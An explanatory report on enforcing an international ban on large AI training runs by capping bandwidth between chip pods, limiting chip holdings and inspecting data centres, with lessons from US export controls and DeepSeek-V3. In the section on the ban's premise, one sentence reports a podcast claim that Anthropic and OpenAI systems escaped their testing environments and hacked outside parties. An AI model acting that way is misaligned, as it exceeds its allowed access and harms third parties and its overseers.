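# Enforcing a ban on AI training by limiting chips and the links between them, with on-site inspectors

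## How large models are trained, and what a training ban would forbid

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make a large model through a training run, a single long calculation that runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A training ban would forbid runs above a stated amount of computation but still let people use existing models. Some researchers want to enforce such a ban through the hardware. Governments would slow the links between groups of chips so that the groups cannot train a model together, limit how many chips anyone may hold, and send inspectors to check both. As of December 2026, no country has adopted such a regime, but there are draft agreements, a few prototypes, and precedents in arms control and export law.

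### The hardware

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000 according to Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible treaty, compared the chip's power consumption to an average home's. Gaming computers also contain fast graphics chips, which Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguishes from AI chips by how quickly they can exchange data with other chips. Hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100, because they lose most of their nominal speed to delays between them and a shortage of memory.

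A server is a computer that holds several AI chips, commonly eight, and servers sit in a cabinet called a rack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification methods, puts the computing capacity of a present-day rack at around that of 100 H100 chips, or 100 H100-equivalents. Racks wired together to work on a single job form a cluster, and one data centre may house tens of thousands of chips.

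Data moves through such a building on three networks. The first and fastest connects the chips within a rack through short, densely packed copper links, which let them behave almost like one very large chip. The second connects the racks through longer cables and switches, often using InfiniBand, a technology also used in supercomputers. It is slower than the first but still far faster than an internet connection. The third connects the building to the outside world, carrying users' requests in and answers out.

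The layout is convenient for enforcement. Fitting a limiter to the copper at the back of a rack would be very awkward, but a technician can unplug the cables that leave the rack and swap them for slower ones or attach a measuring device. This leads to the idea of a pod, a group of chips with fast links inside and capped links to everything outside. Scher's example was a pod of 64 chips.

### What moves between the chips

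A large language model is a list of hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the first and usually most data-heavy stage, the model learns to predict text. The developer loads many copies of the model onto the cluster and gives each copy different text. Each copy makes predictions, compares them with the actual text, and calculates how every parameter should change to improve them. This list of changes, called the gradient, has an entry for every parameter, so it is about as long as the model itself. The copies then combine their gradients, apply the same adjustment, and start on the next batch of text. A run repeats this thousands or even millions of times. In the standard method, no copy can continue until it has the others' results, so the links between pods carry enormous volumes of data at every step.

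Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, requires no such exchange. Each copy of the model takes in text and produces text without using data from any other copy. The only large transfer happens when the operator first loads the model onto the chips.

Proposals put the cap around a pod rather than around each chip because a large model does not fit on one chip. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) point out in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that engineers spread a single copy over dozens of chips, sometimes the low hundreds, and that these chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another, in inference as much as in training. A cap inside that group would therefore cripple inference too. The pod has to be big enough to hold a whole copy, so that the cap restricts only traffic between copies.

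Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is harder to distinguish from inference by its use of bandwidth. The model makes many attempts at tasks, such as programming problems, and the developer adjusts it according to the scores. Producing the attempts is inference. The chips that do it send the attempts, mostly text, to other chips that compute the adjustments, and periodically receive updated parameters in return. Only the chips that compute the adjustments have to exchange gradients. A bandwidth cap relies on the sharp difference between pre-training and inference, but a developer who does mostly reinforcement learning needs much less bandwidth between pods than pre-training does.

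### What the ban would forbid

The most detailed public draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published it in November 2025. It measures training runs in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and sorts them by their total:

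| Size of the training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval, under monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If it runs at half that rate in practice, one chip would need about 63 years to reach the upper threshold, and a thousand chips would need about 23 days. A single chip could reach the lower threshold in under eight months.

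These limits are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both were already in wide use in 2025, and training either of them again would be illegal. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They also expect the same amount of computation to produce more capable models over time, citing an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that pace, 10^24 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today, about twice what was used to train DeepSeek-R1. A fixed threshold would therefore allow increasingly capable models, so the draft also restricts research into better training methods. In the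 talk, Scher said that checking compliance with that research ban was one of the plan's weak points.

The rest of the draft is meant to make the thresholds enforceable. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, where inspectors would have continuing access. The United States and China would lead the arrangement through an executive council and bring in other states. It would last until its members judged that the danger had passed, which could take decades.

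The ban would leave existing models usable, on the premise that no model already trained can do catastrophic harm merely by running. If one could, Scher and colleagues write, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. In August 2025 Scher said that, as far as was known, nobody had yet trained such a model. The premise now looks less secure. In August 2026 Kevin Frazier, host of a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, said that systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments the month before and hacked outside parties, which their developers had not intended. Those incidents were well short of catastrophe, but the ban would allow those systems to keep running.

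The MIRI authors want to ban training because they fear artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every kind of mental work. A model's behaviour emerges from training instead of being programmed line by line, and no one can reliably give a model a chosen goal or read off the goals it has. They think a superintelligence built this way could well end in human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would be intolerable. Since no one can tell in advance which training run would produce one, they want to stop well before that point. Scher compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. They want everyone to stop together, because a country that paused alone would only give the lead to the next country.

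Many people dispute this. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at all tasks, while the rest gave it a lower chance. When another research group proposed a temporary pause in 2026, Semafor reported criticism from accelerationists, who favour faster development and reject the idea that superintelligent AI must end in ruin. The agreement would also have drawbacks, some of which Scher and colleagues list: useful AI that nobody builds, the loss of the American lead, secrets leaked through inspections, and new surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

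### Why limit the links and not just switch off the chips

To enforce a ban, governments would have to find out whether a given data centre was training a model or serving customers, and the same chips do both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that outward signs such as power consumption would probably not be enough to distinguish the two if a state was trying to hide the difference. A verifier who cannot tell them apart can always have the chips switched off, but that stops every service running on them as well as the training.

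Limiting the links avoids this problem because the verifier only has to make sure that the pods cannot exchange gradients at a useful speed, without working out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and an outside connection wide enough for the text of requests and answers but far too narrow for gradients. They think operators could set this up with small changes to existing equipment. Verifiers would need physical access to the machines but would not need to see the code. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that such a limit restricts only the amount and speed of traffic, so a verifier does not have to read customers' messages or learn a company's trade secrets.

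A bandwidth cap does not limit training inside a pod, though, so the size of the pod matters as much as the bandwidth of its connection. At the speed assumed above, a pod of 128 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about six months without sending any gradients outside. Newer chips would get there sooner.

The more basic objection is that the chips would still be there, so a government that threw out the inspectors and reconnected the cables could start a forbidden run almost at once. Breakout time, the time from openly breaking the rules to completing such a run, would be short. Scher and colleagues concede this, and write that if countries instead dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips running as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept, and they count on quick detection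 and firm enforcement to make up for the short breakout time. How good this compromise is depends on how fast other states would act, and nobody has evidence on that.

### Where the idea came from

Shavit's 2023 paper set out one of the first full designs for checking compliance with rules on training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory, and the operator would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched the declared runs. Governments would track chip sales so that no one could build up a hidden stock. The design did not involve slowing anything down. Shavit noted that inference needs far less communication between chips than training, but treated this as a limitation of the scheme, because once someone has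 trained a forbidden model, others can copy it and run it on ordinary consumer hardware.

In a 2024 paper for the American research organisation RAND, Kulp and colleagues proposed a way to use the same fact. Their "Fixed Set" was a small group of tightly linked chips that could not easily be connected to others. Both later reports on bandwidth limits credit them with the idea. Scher and Thiergart, in a report dated November 2024 and posted to the preprint server arXiv in June 2025, worked out the theory, suggested tentative limits and called the method especially promising. In the 2025 talk, Scher presented it as one of several candidates, alongside chips that report on their own activity and rerunning sample workloads. Scher left open how large the pods should be and whether the method would still work if techniques for training over slow links improved.

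The idea reached a wider public on 9 July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast with a bad outcome for humanity. *Plan A* is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the United States and China hold off superintelligence until 2040. According to an unofficial digest, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the two countries declare their computing hardware and the whole world pauses new training runs, probably through checks that allow only inference. Training resumes after long negotiations, under rules that require the leading companies to publish their methods.

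The pause in *Plan A* is transitional, while the halt in the MIRI draft could last for decades. The AI Futures Project doubts that a long halt would hold, because treaties lapse and a longer halt gives a secret project more time to succeed. But *Plan A* also lets countries keep building data centres, which makes the breakout problem worse. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*'s follow-up post on open research questions, discusses Tom Davidson's criticism that the extra chips are "dry tinder" that would speed up a race if the deal collapsed. The scenario addresses this by putting China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them, on the theory that each owner would destroy its chips rather than lose them.

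Kokotajlo argued in an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the checking is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that countries could declare (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The initial equipment would cost billions of dollars. *Plan A* gives its proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

Specialists disagree about whether slower links would hold back training at all. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype, published on 30 July 2026, and judged the approach promising despite several major drawbacks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more sceptical, arguing that limits on communication alone might barely slow a developer who relies on reinforcement learning, because most of that work is inference, which the cap is meant to allow.

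## What US export controls on chip links achieved

US export controls provide real-world evidence on whether slower links would hold back training. From October 2022 to November 2023, the US restricted sales of AI chips to China based partly on the speed of the chips' links. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese companies chips with slower links. One of those companies, DeepSeek, used about two thousand of them to train a model that came close to the best American models of the time.

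### The 2022 rule and the chips made to fit it

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of goods with military uses, introduced the restriction in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) to slow China's military use of AI and supercomputers.

The rule covered a chip only if its links could carry a total of at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) and its processing score was at least 4,800. The link total counted both directions of every connection except those to memory. The score is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip covered by the rule to China, and the Bureau presumed that it would refuse most applications.

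The link condition exempted gaming chips, which can be fast at arithmetic but exchange data slowly. It covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed, so a manufacturer could not comply by lowering the speed with a software setting that the customer could undo. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the highest speeds listed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

Both numbers sat almost exactly on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. A manufacturer could escape the rule by missing either of them, and Nvidia gave up link speed. It introduced the A800 in November 2022 as a substitute for the A100, and the H800 in March 2023 as a substitute for the newer H100. Nvidia's specifications give these figures, along with those for the H20, a chip it designed after the rule changed:

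| Chip | Processing score | Links between chips in a server |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s |

The H800 had less than half the H100's NVLink speed but kept all the processing speed that matters for AI. NVLink connects the chips inside one server, and Nvidia left the network between servers unchanged. DeepSeek's H800 servers each had eight InfiniBand connections, one per chip, with 50 GB/s in each direction, which is also the usual arrangement for H100s. Proposals for pods would instead slow the network between servers and leave NVLink unchanged.

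### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, the model underlying the better-known R1. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek estimated the total cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs. By the standard estimate, pre-training used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit in the MIRI draft.

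V3 put heavy demands on the links. It contains many sub-networks called experts, and each fragment of text passes through only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic, but the fragments have to travel to the chips that hold their experts. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers and sent each fragment to at most four of those servers. It sent part of the data as 8-bit numbers, half the usual size. A scheduling method called DualPipe kept the chips computing on one batch while data from another was in transit. In a later paper on the hardware, DeepSeek's engineers wrote that they had avoided tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations across several chips, because the H800's reduced links made it inefficient.

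DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage traffic between chips, though clusters with faster links also use some processing for communication. The work also required engineers who could program the chips at a very low level, and not every company has them.

A rough comparison suggests that the total loss was small. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with full-speed links, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million chip-hours by its own figures. That is about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, and V3's pre-training works out to the same rate. The close match is partly luck, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while V3's design is harder to run efficiently than Llama's. Nobody has published results from the same training run on both chips, which would settle the matter.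 Still, this result would be hard to explain if losing more than half the link speed had severely slowed training.

The loss was small because a chip can compute and send data at the same time. Suppose the arithmetic in one training step takes ten seconds and the data transfer takes three. At half the link speed, the transfer takes six seconds, and with good scheduling the step still takes ten. At a thousandth of the speed, the transfer takes 50 minutes, and the chips spend nearly all that time waiting.

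V3 is good evidence against mild limits, but it is weak evidence about severe ones. DeepSeek's engineers reported that the traffic between servers for the experts took about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek had already used up most of its slack. If those links had been a thousand times slower and DeepSeek had changed nothing else, the 54 days of training would have become roughly 150 years. A real developer would change a great deal, starting with how often the chips exchange data, but V3 doesn't show how well that would work because DeepSeek never had to try it.

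### Why the 2023 rule dropped link speed

The US government dropped the link condition more than a year before V3 appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, removed interconnect bandwidth from the test for restricted chips, as the National Law Review noted. Officials wrote in the rule that they had learned of chips below the old limits that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

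A processing score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence, which meant the A800 and the H800 now needed one. The Bureau of Industry and Security also foresaw that buyers might order more of a smaller chip, so it added a limit on performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Exporters could ship some weaker data-centre chips below these limits to China if they notified the Bureau and it did not object within 25 days.

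Without a link condition, regulators needed another way to spare gaming chips, so they exempted chips that score below 4,800 and that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. A manufacturer's marketing is a weaker test than a measurement of the hardware, so link speed had been somewhat useful for separating gaming chips from data-centre chips, even though limiting it failed to restrict training.

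Nvidia's next product for China was the H20. Its score of about 2,370 was just under the 2,400 at which the intermediate band began, and its density of roughly 2.9 was just under another cut-off of 3.2. Because the rules didn't limit link speed, Nvidia restored it to 900 GB/s. The H20 was slow at training but good at inference, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had sent it a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The letter, addressed to one company, made link speed a criterion again. That summer the government agreed to license the H20.

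### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Some restricted chips reached China despite the controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. The Information, a news outlet, has alleged that a single set of business ties enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China.

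Grunewald and Fist's range is wide because so little is known about chip smuggling. Even the low end would be a problem for a training ban, since ten thousand chips would make almost five clusters the size of DeepSeek's. Smuggling on that scale hardly matters when the aim is to keep a rival's industry behind, but it could supply one forbidden training run if the buyer could gather the chips in one place and wire them together.

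Confusion about the rules has also hampered enforcement. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. That left it unclear whether sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the resulting gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, although Trump officials disputed that the gap existed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote in guidance dated 31 May that such sales had always required a licence, under a provision older than the Diffusion Rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers were examining whether officials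 had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips that involved Nvidia and Singapore.

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent a cluster in another country, send its data there, train a model and download the result, so no chip crosses a border. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed this out, and in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. A rule on rented computing did not follow until November 2026.

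Developers could evade a national limit on links in the same way. If their country required them to split clusters into pods, they could rent a cluster with full-speed links in another country, where the chips would be held legally.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Two measures from 2026 set most of the current US policy on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, loosened the controls by having officials decide applications to export chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has the same processing speed and 900 GB/s links as the H100, so the United States may now license a chip with more than twice the link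 speed of the H800, which it blocked in 2023.

The rule sets no limit on link speed, but exporters have to declare it. An independent American laboratory has to confirm the declared specifications by testing a sample from every shipment. For each chip model, the total processing capacity shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The exporter also has to describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening remote users, and list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that, without the Bureau's permission, nobody will give undisclosed users the weights of models trained on those chips.

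The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has, since 19 November, required a licence to supply chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that the supplier knows will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" throughout to mean all AI, following an executive order that made it the official term, and not the superintelligence that MIRI fears.

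According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, "significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. A customer renting just under this amount could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about a month at half the chips' peak speed, so the export threshold would be far too high for the MIRI ban.

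The count includes "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

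Reports earlier in 2026 described a draft rule that would have made buyers of very large numbers of chips accept on-site inspections. That requirement does not appear to have become law, as neither the summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes it. The November rule leaves suppliers and data centres to investigate their own customers, and the Bureau has few officers abroad to check on them.

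### The same method at home

An export-style limit sets a technical threshold, requires a licence for anything above it and puts conditions on how the licence holder uses the hardware. Chipmakers usually respond by altering a product to stay below the threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800. Within a country, the threshold might be the number of chips an operator may join with fast links. An operator who wanted a larger group would need a licence, which could require on-site inspectors or restrict the chips to inference. Operators who wanted to avoid licensing would split their clusters into pods or buy chips built with fixed link limits.

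The 2022 rule restricted the total link speed of each chip, which is easy to look up and identical for every unit sold. A severe cap on every chip would cripple inference, so a training ban would have to limit the links leaving each pod, or group of connected chips, instead. A technician can change that wiring in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to keep checking each pod, whereas a laboratory can test a chip once before export.

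Export rules also take effect when a chip is sold. DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were legal, and the 2023 rule did not cover chips already in Chinese data centres. A limit on every large cluster would have to cover chips already in use, including those in the United States, which export law has never restricted. In the United States, this would probably require a new statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for these rules, authorises the government to control exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, but not the operation of domestic clusters.

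A mutual limit would also change governments' incentives. A government that restricts a rival's chips wants the restriction to work, and the cost to its own companies is mostly lost sales. Once it restricts its own clusters as well, it has a reason to overlook violations at home, and the rival has no reason to take its word. Each side therefore needs a way to check the other, whereas export controls need only one government's officials. Smuggling might become harder, because smugglers could no longer divert chips from a large, lawful market for unrestricted clusters, and the receiving country's government would at least have promised to look for smuggled chips.

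The Bureau was also slow to correct its mistakes. It took a year to replace a link threshold that Nvidia had got around within weeks, and three years to adopt a rule on the rental problem after acknowledging it. Those delays were tolerable for a policy meant to slow a competitor, but they would be too long for a ban on training, because a forbidden run could be over in weeks.

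## How much data training and inference need to move

Halving the speed of some links did little to slow DeepSeek, so a cap that enforces a training ban would have to be far tighter, while still leaving enough bandwidth for inference. In ordinary pre-training of a large model, a pod sends roughly a hundred thousand to a million times as much data as a pod answering text requests, which leaves plenty of room to set a cap between the two. That gap narrows if developers find ways to train with less traffic, or if customers send long documents and images.

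### Traffic in training

The simplest case is a pod that holds one complete copy of the model and exchanges gradients with the other copies at every step. Its average traffic in each direction is:

traffic = size of the gradient ÷ length of a step

The size of the gradient is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as an example. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient is 1,340 gigabytes (GB). If a step takes ten seconds, the pod has to send 134 GB every second and receive the same amount. They round this to 10^11 bytes a second.

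Scher and Thiergart got nearly the same answer for Llama 3.1 405B from Meta's published figures. The model's gradient is about 812 GB and a training step took 6.2 seconds, which works out to 131 GB/s each way.

The length of a step is the least certain of these numbers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude, and a developer can lengthen the step by giving each copy more text to process. Sending one byte per number instead of two would halve the traffic. But both calculations assume that a central server collects and averages the gradients, which is the method that moves the least data. Companies generally use faster methods that move more data per copy.

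The gap arises because the adjustments exchanged in training are far larger than the text being processed. In the Llama run, each copy of the model ran on 128 H100s. In each step, a copy took in 131,072 tokens (words or parts of words), or 278 kilobytes of text, and had to send out 812 GB of adjustments, about three million times as much. Faster chips don't change this ratio, because they speed up both flows equally. A developer can lower it by processing more text between exchanges or by compressing the adjustments.

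A developer could also split one copy of the model across several pods. A model processes text through a series of layers, so one pod could run the first few layers and send its intermediate results to the next pod. The traffic from this method, called pipeline parallelism, depends on the amount of text, not the number of parameters. For each token, Llama passes 16,384 numbers from one layer to the next, and in training it passes as many back. At two bytes per number, that is about 65 KB in training, compared with roughly two bytes for the token itself.

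The gap is therefore narrower than for gradients, though still wide. Scher and Thiergart tried a model designed to pass only 5,000 numbers between layers. It could process 12.5 tokens a second through a 125 KB/s link, while the Llama run processed 2.6 million tokens a second. Even if the developer compressed the data a hundredfold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than the Llama run.

### Traffic in inference

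A pod that serves text has to receive the requests and send the answers:

traffic = number of chips × tokens per second per chip × bytes per token

Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a pod of 72 chips, the size of a current Nvidia rack, with each chip handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token. That gives inference traffic of about 1.4 megabytes (MB) a second, roughly 100,000 times less than training. Scher and Thiergart calculated 85 kilobytes (KB) a second for 128 H100s running Llama, about 1.5 million times less than training. The two training figures are almost the same, so nearly all the difference between these ratios comes from inference. Scher and Thiergart's H100s handled about 310 tokens a second each, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume newer chips and a model that uses only a small share of its parameters for any one token.

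Ten thousand tokens a second is a reasonable figure for a chip working at high volume. In *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison*, a benchmark by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips reached 12,350 tokens a second per chip while giving each user 95 tokens a second. When each user got 240, the rate per chip fell to 961, because a chip serving fewer users at once answers each one faster but produces fewer tokens overall. The results for the newer Vera Rubin rack in Nvidia's *AI Inference* work out to about 16,400 tokens a second per chip, which would raise the pod's traffic to 2.4 MB/s.

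Commercial services run below these peaks. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports DeepSeek's figures for one day of its own service. The service took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion, at a cost of $87,072 at $2 per chip-hour. That implies about 1,800 chips, each handling an average of 5,000 tokens a second.

Two bytes per token is low for real traffic, however. Lucid Computing, which is building a prototype cap, allows four bytes per token for plain text in its design, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, then triples this to cover encryption, formatting and repeated transmissions. At 12 bytes per token, the pod in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's example would need 8.6 MB/s.

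These figures include only requests and answers, so they hold only if each pod contains everything it needs to run the model. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a 72-chip rack delivered up to 4.4 times as much output per chip as separate servers linked at 50 GB/s per chip, and that link speed is far above any proposed cap.

### How much a cap slows training

Once sending the gradient takes much longer than the arithmetic, the slowdown is approximately:

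slowdown = (size of the gradient ÷ cap) ÷ computing time per step

With a cap of 1 MB/s, DeepSeek-R1's gradient for one training step would take 15.5 days to leave the pod. The arithmetic for that step takes ten seconds, so training would run about 134,000 times slower. With a cap of 10 MB/s, it would run about 13,400 times slower.

Doubling the computing time per step halves the slowdown, so a developer would want to process more text between exchanges. This helps only up to a point because, as Lucid Computing's analysis notes, a model learns less from each token once the batches get very large. The analysis allows four million tokens per copy per step, which it describes as generous by published standards. Low-communication training, in which each copy makes many adjustments of its own before exchanging anything, reduces the slowdown more.

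If the step length stays the same, doubling a model's parameters doubles the slowdown. On the same pod with the same text, however, doubling the parameters also doubles the computing time, so the slowdown doesn't change. Models like DeepSeek-R1 are an exception because they use only some of their parameters for each token. R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion, but the copies still have to exchange adjustments for all of them. A cap therefore slows R1 about 18 times as much as a conventional model that needs the same amount of arithmetic.

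When a model is too large for one pod, the developer has to divide each copy among several pods, and each pod sends only its share of the gradient. Lucid Computing considers a 60-trillion-parameter model with each copy spread over 36 racks. Each rack would have to move 3.3 TB per step, which takes 26,700 seconds at Lucid's proposed cap of 125 MB/s. The computation for each step takes 9.3 seconds, so the gradient traffic alone would make training about 2,900 times slower.

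### Images, long conversations and agents

Images take up much more data than text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small trial, a cluster of only four chips producing one large image every two seconds had traffic peaks of about 700 KB/s, close to their proposed limit of 1 MB/s. Short videos caused less traffic because each one took so long to compute. Images that users send in are a bigger problem for a full rack. Lucid Computing estimates that these take 50 to 150 bytes per token, so a rack processing mostly images at full speed would receive 30 to 60 MB/s, compared with 5 to 6 MB/s for text.

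Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and watching the others more closely, or compressing images before they reach the link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator negotiate a higher limit by demonstrating an unusual need. Both approaches give a dishonest operator a reason to claim that its pods handle images.

Long conversations cause a different difficulty because each request takes longer to send. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describe a benchmark built from real sessions with coding agents, which are models that write and test software by themselves. The median request contained 140,000 tokens, because the agent's program resends the whole conversation each time. At four bytes per token, this is 560 KB, which would take more than five seconds to send over a link capped at 100 KB/s.

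The model rarely has to process all of this text again. It keeps intermediate results from earlier requests in a key-value cache, which SemiAnalysis calculated could cover up to 99.2% of the input in the median case. If the pod kept the text as well, the agent's program would have to send only the new part, about 1,100 tokens.

The cache is far too large to move over a capped link. DeepSeek's engineers put it at about 70 KB per token for V3, so a conversation of 140,000 tokens needs almost 10 GB. Transferring that would take 80 seconds at 125 MB/s and nearly three hours at 1 MB/s. Data centres now move these caches routinely. SemiAnalysis describes services in which some servers read the requests and pass the cache to others that write the answers, and DeepSeek's service read 56% of its input tokens from a cache on disk. Under a cap, the disks and both kinds of server would have to be in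 the same pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not include such caches in their experiments.

A conversation would also have to return to the same pod each time. Lucid Computing's design prevents this by sending every request to a random pod, to make it hard for pods to pass training data to one another. The pod that receives a request would then usually have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. If 99.2% of a session's input could have come from the cache, the pods would have to process up to 125 times as much input. Lucid expects random routing to affect performance and calls for more research on how much. For coding agents, it could burden operators far more than the cap itself.

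Agents also use tools such as web searches and test programs. Lucid would run these outside the pod. The model writes out a tool call, another computer runs it, and the result comes back as a new request. This keeps general internet traffic off the capped link, but everything the tool returns has to cross it, along with the rest of the conversation. A hundred tool calls at 140,000 tokens each would send 56 MB into the pods, which would take almost a minute at 1 MB/s even if no one else were using the link. Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s could handle this, because a rack without a cache can read at most about 450,000 tokens a second, and text alone cannot come close to filling the link at that rate.

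### Four proposed caps

The proposed caps differ by more than a thousandfold. The lowest comes from the sceptical essay on verification methods, which argues that caps may not slow reinforcement learning.

| Proposed cap, each way | Applied to | Basis for the figure | Time to send DeepSeek-R1's gradient once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | A rack of about 100 H100-equivalents | Google's average text traffic | 155 days |
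| 125 KB/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 128 H100s | Llama inference and estimated low-communication training | 124 days |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | A server | Trials on two servers with two chips each | 16 days |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | A rack of 72 newer chips | The heaviest lawful traffic, with room to spare | 3 hours |

Any of these bandwidth limits would make ordinary pre-training too slow to be practical. Even at 125 MB/s, a training step that normally takes ten seconds would take three hours, about a thousand times as long.

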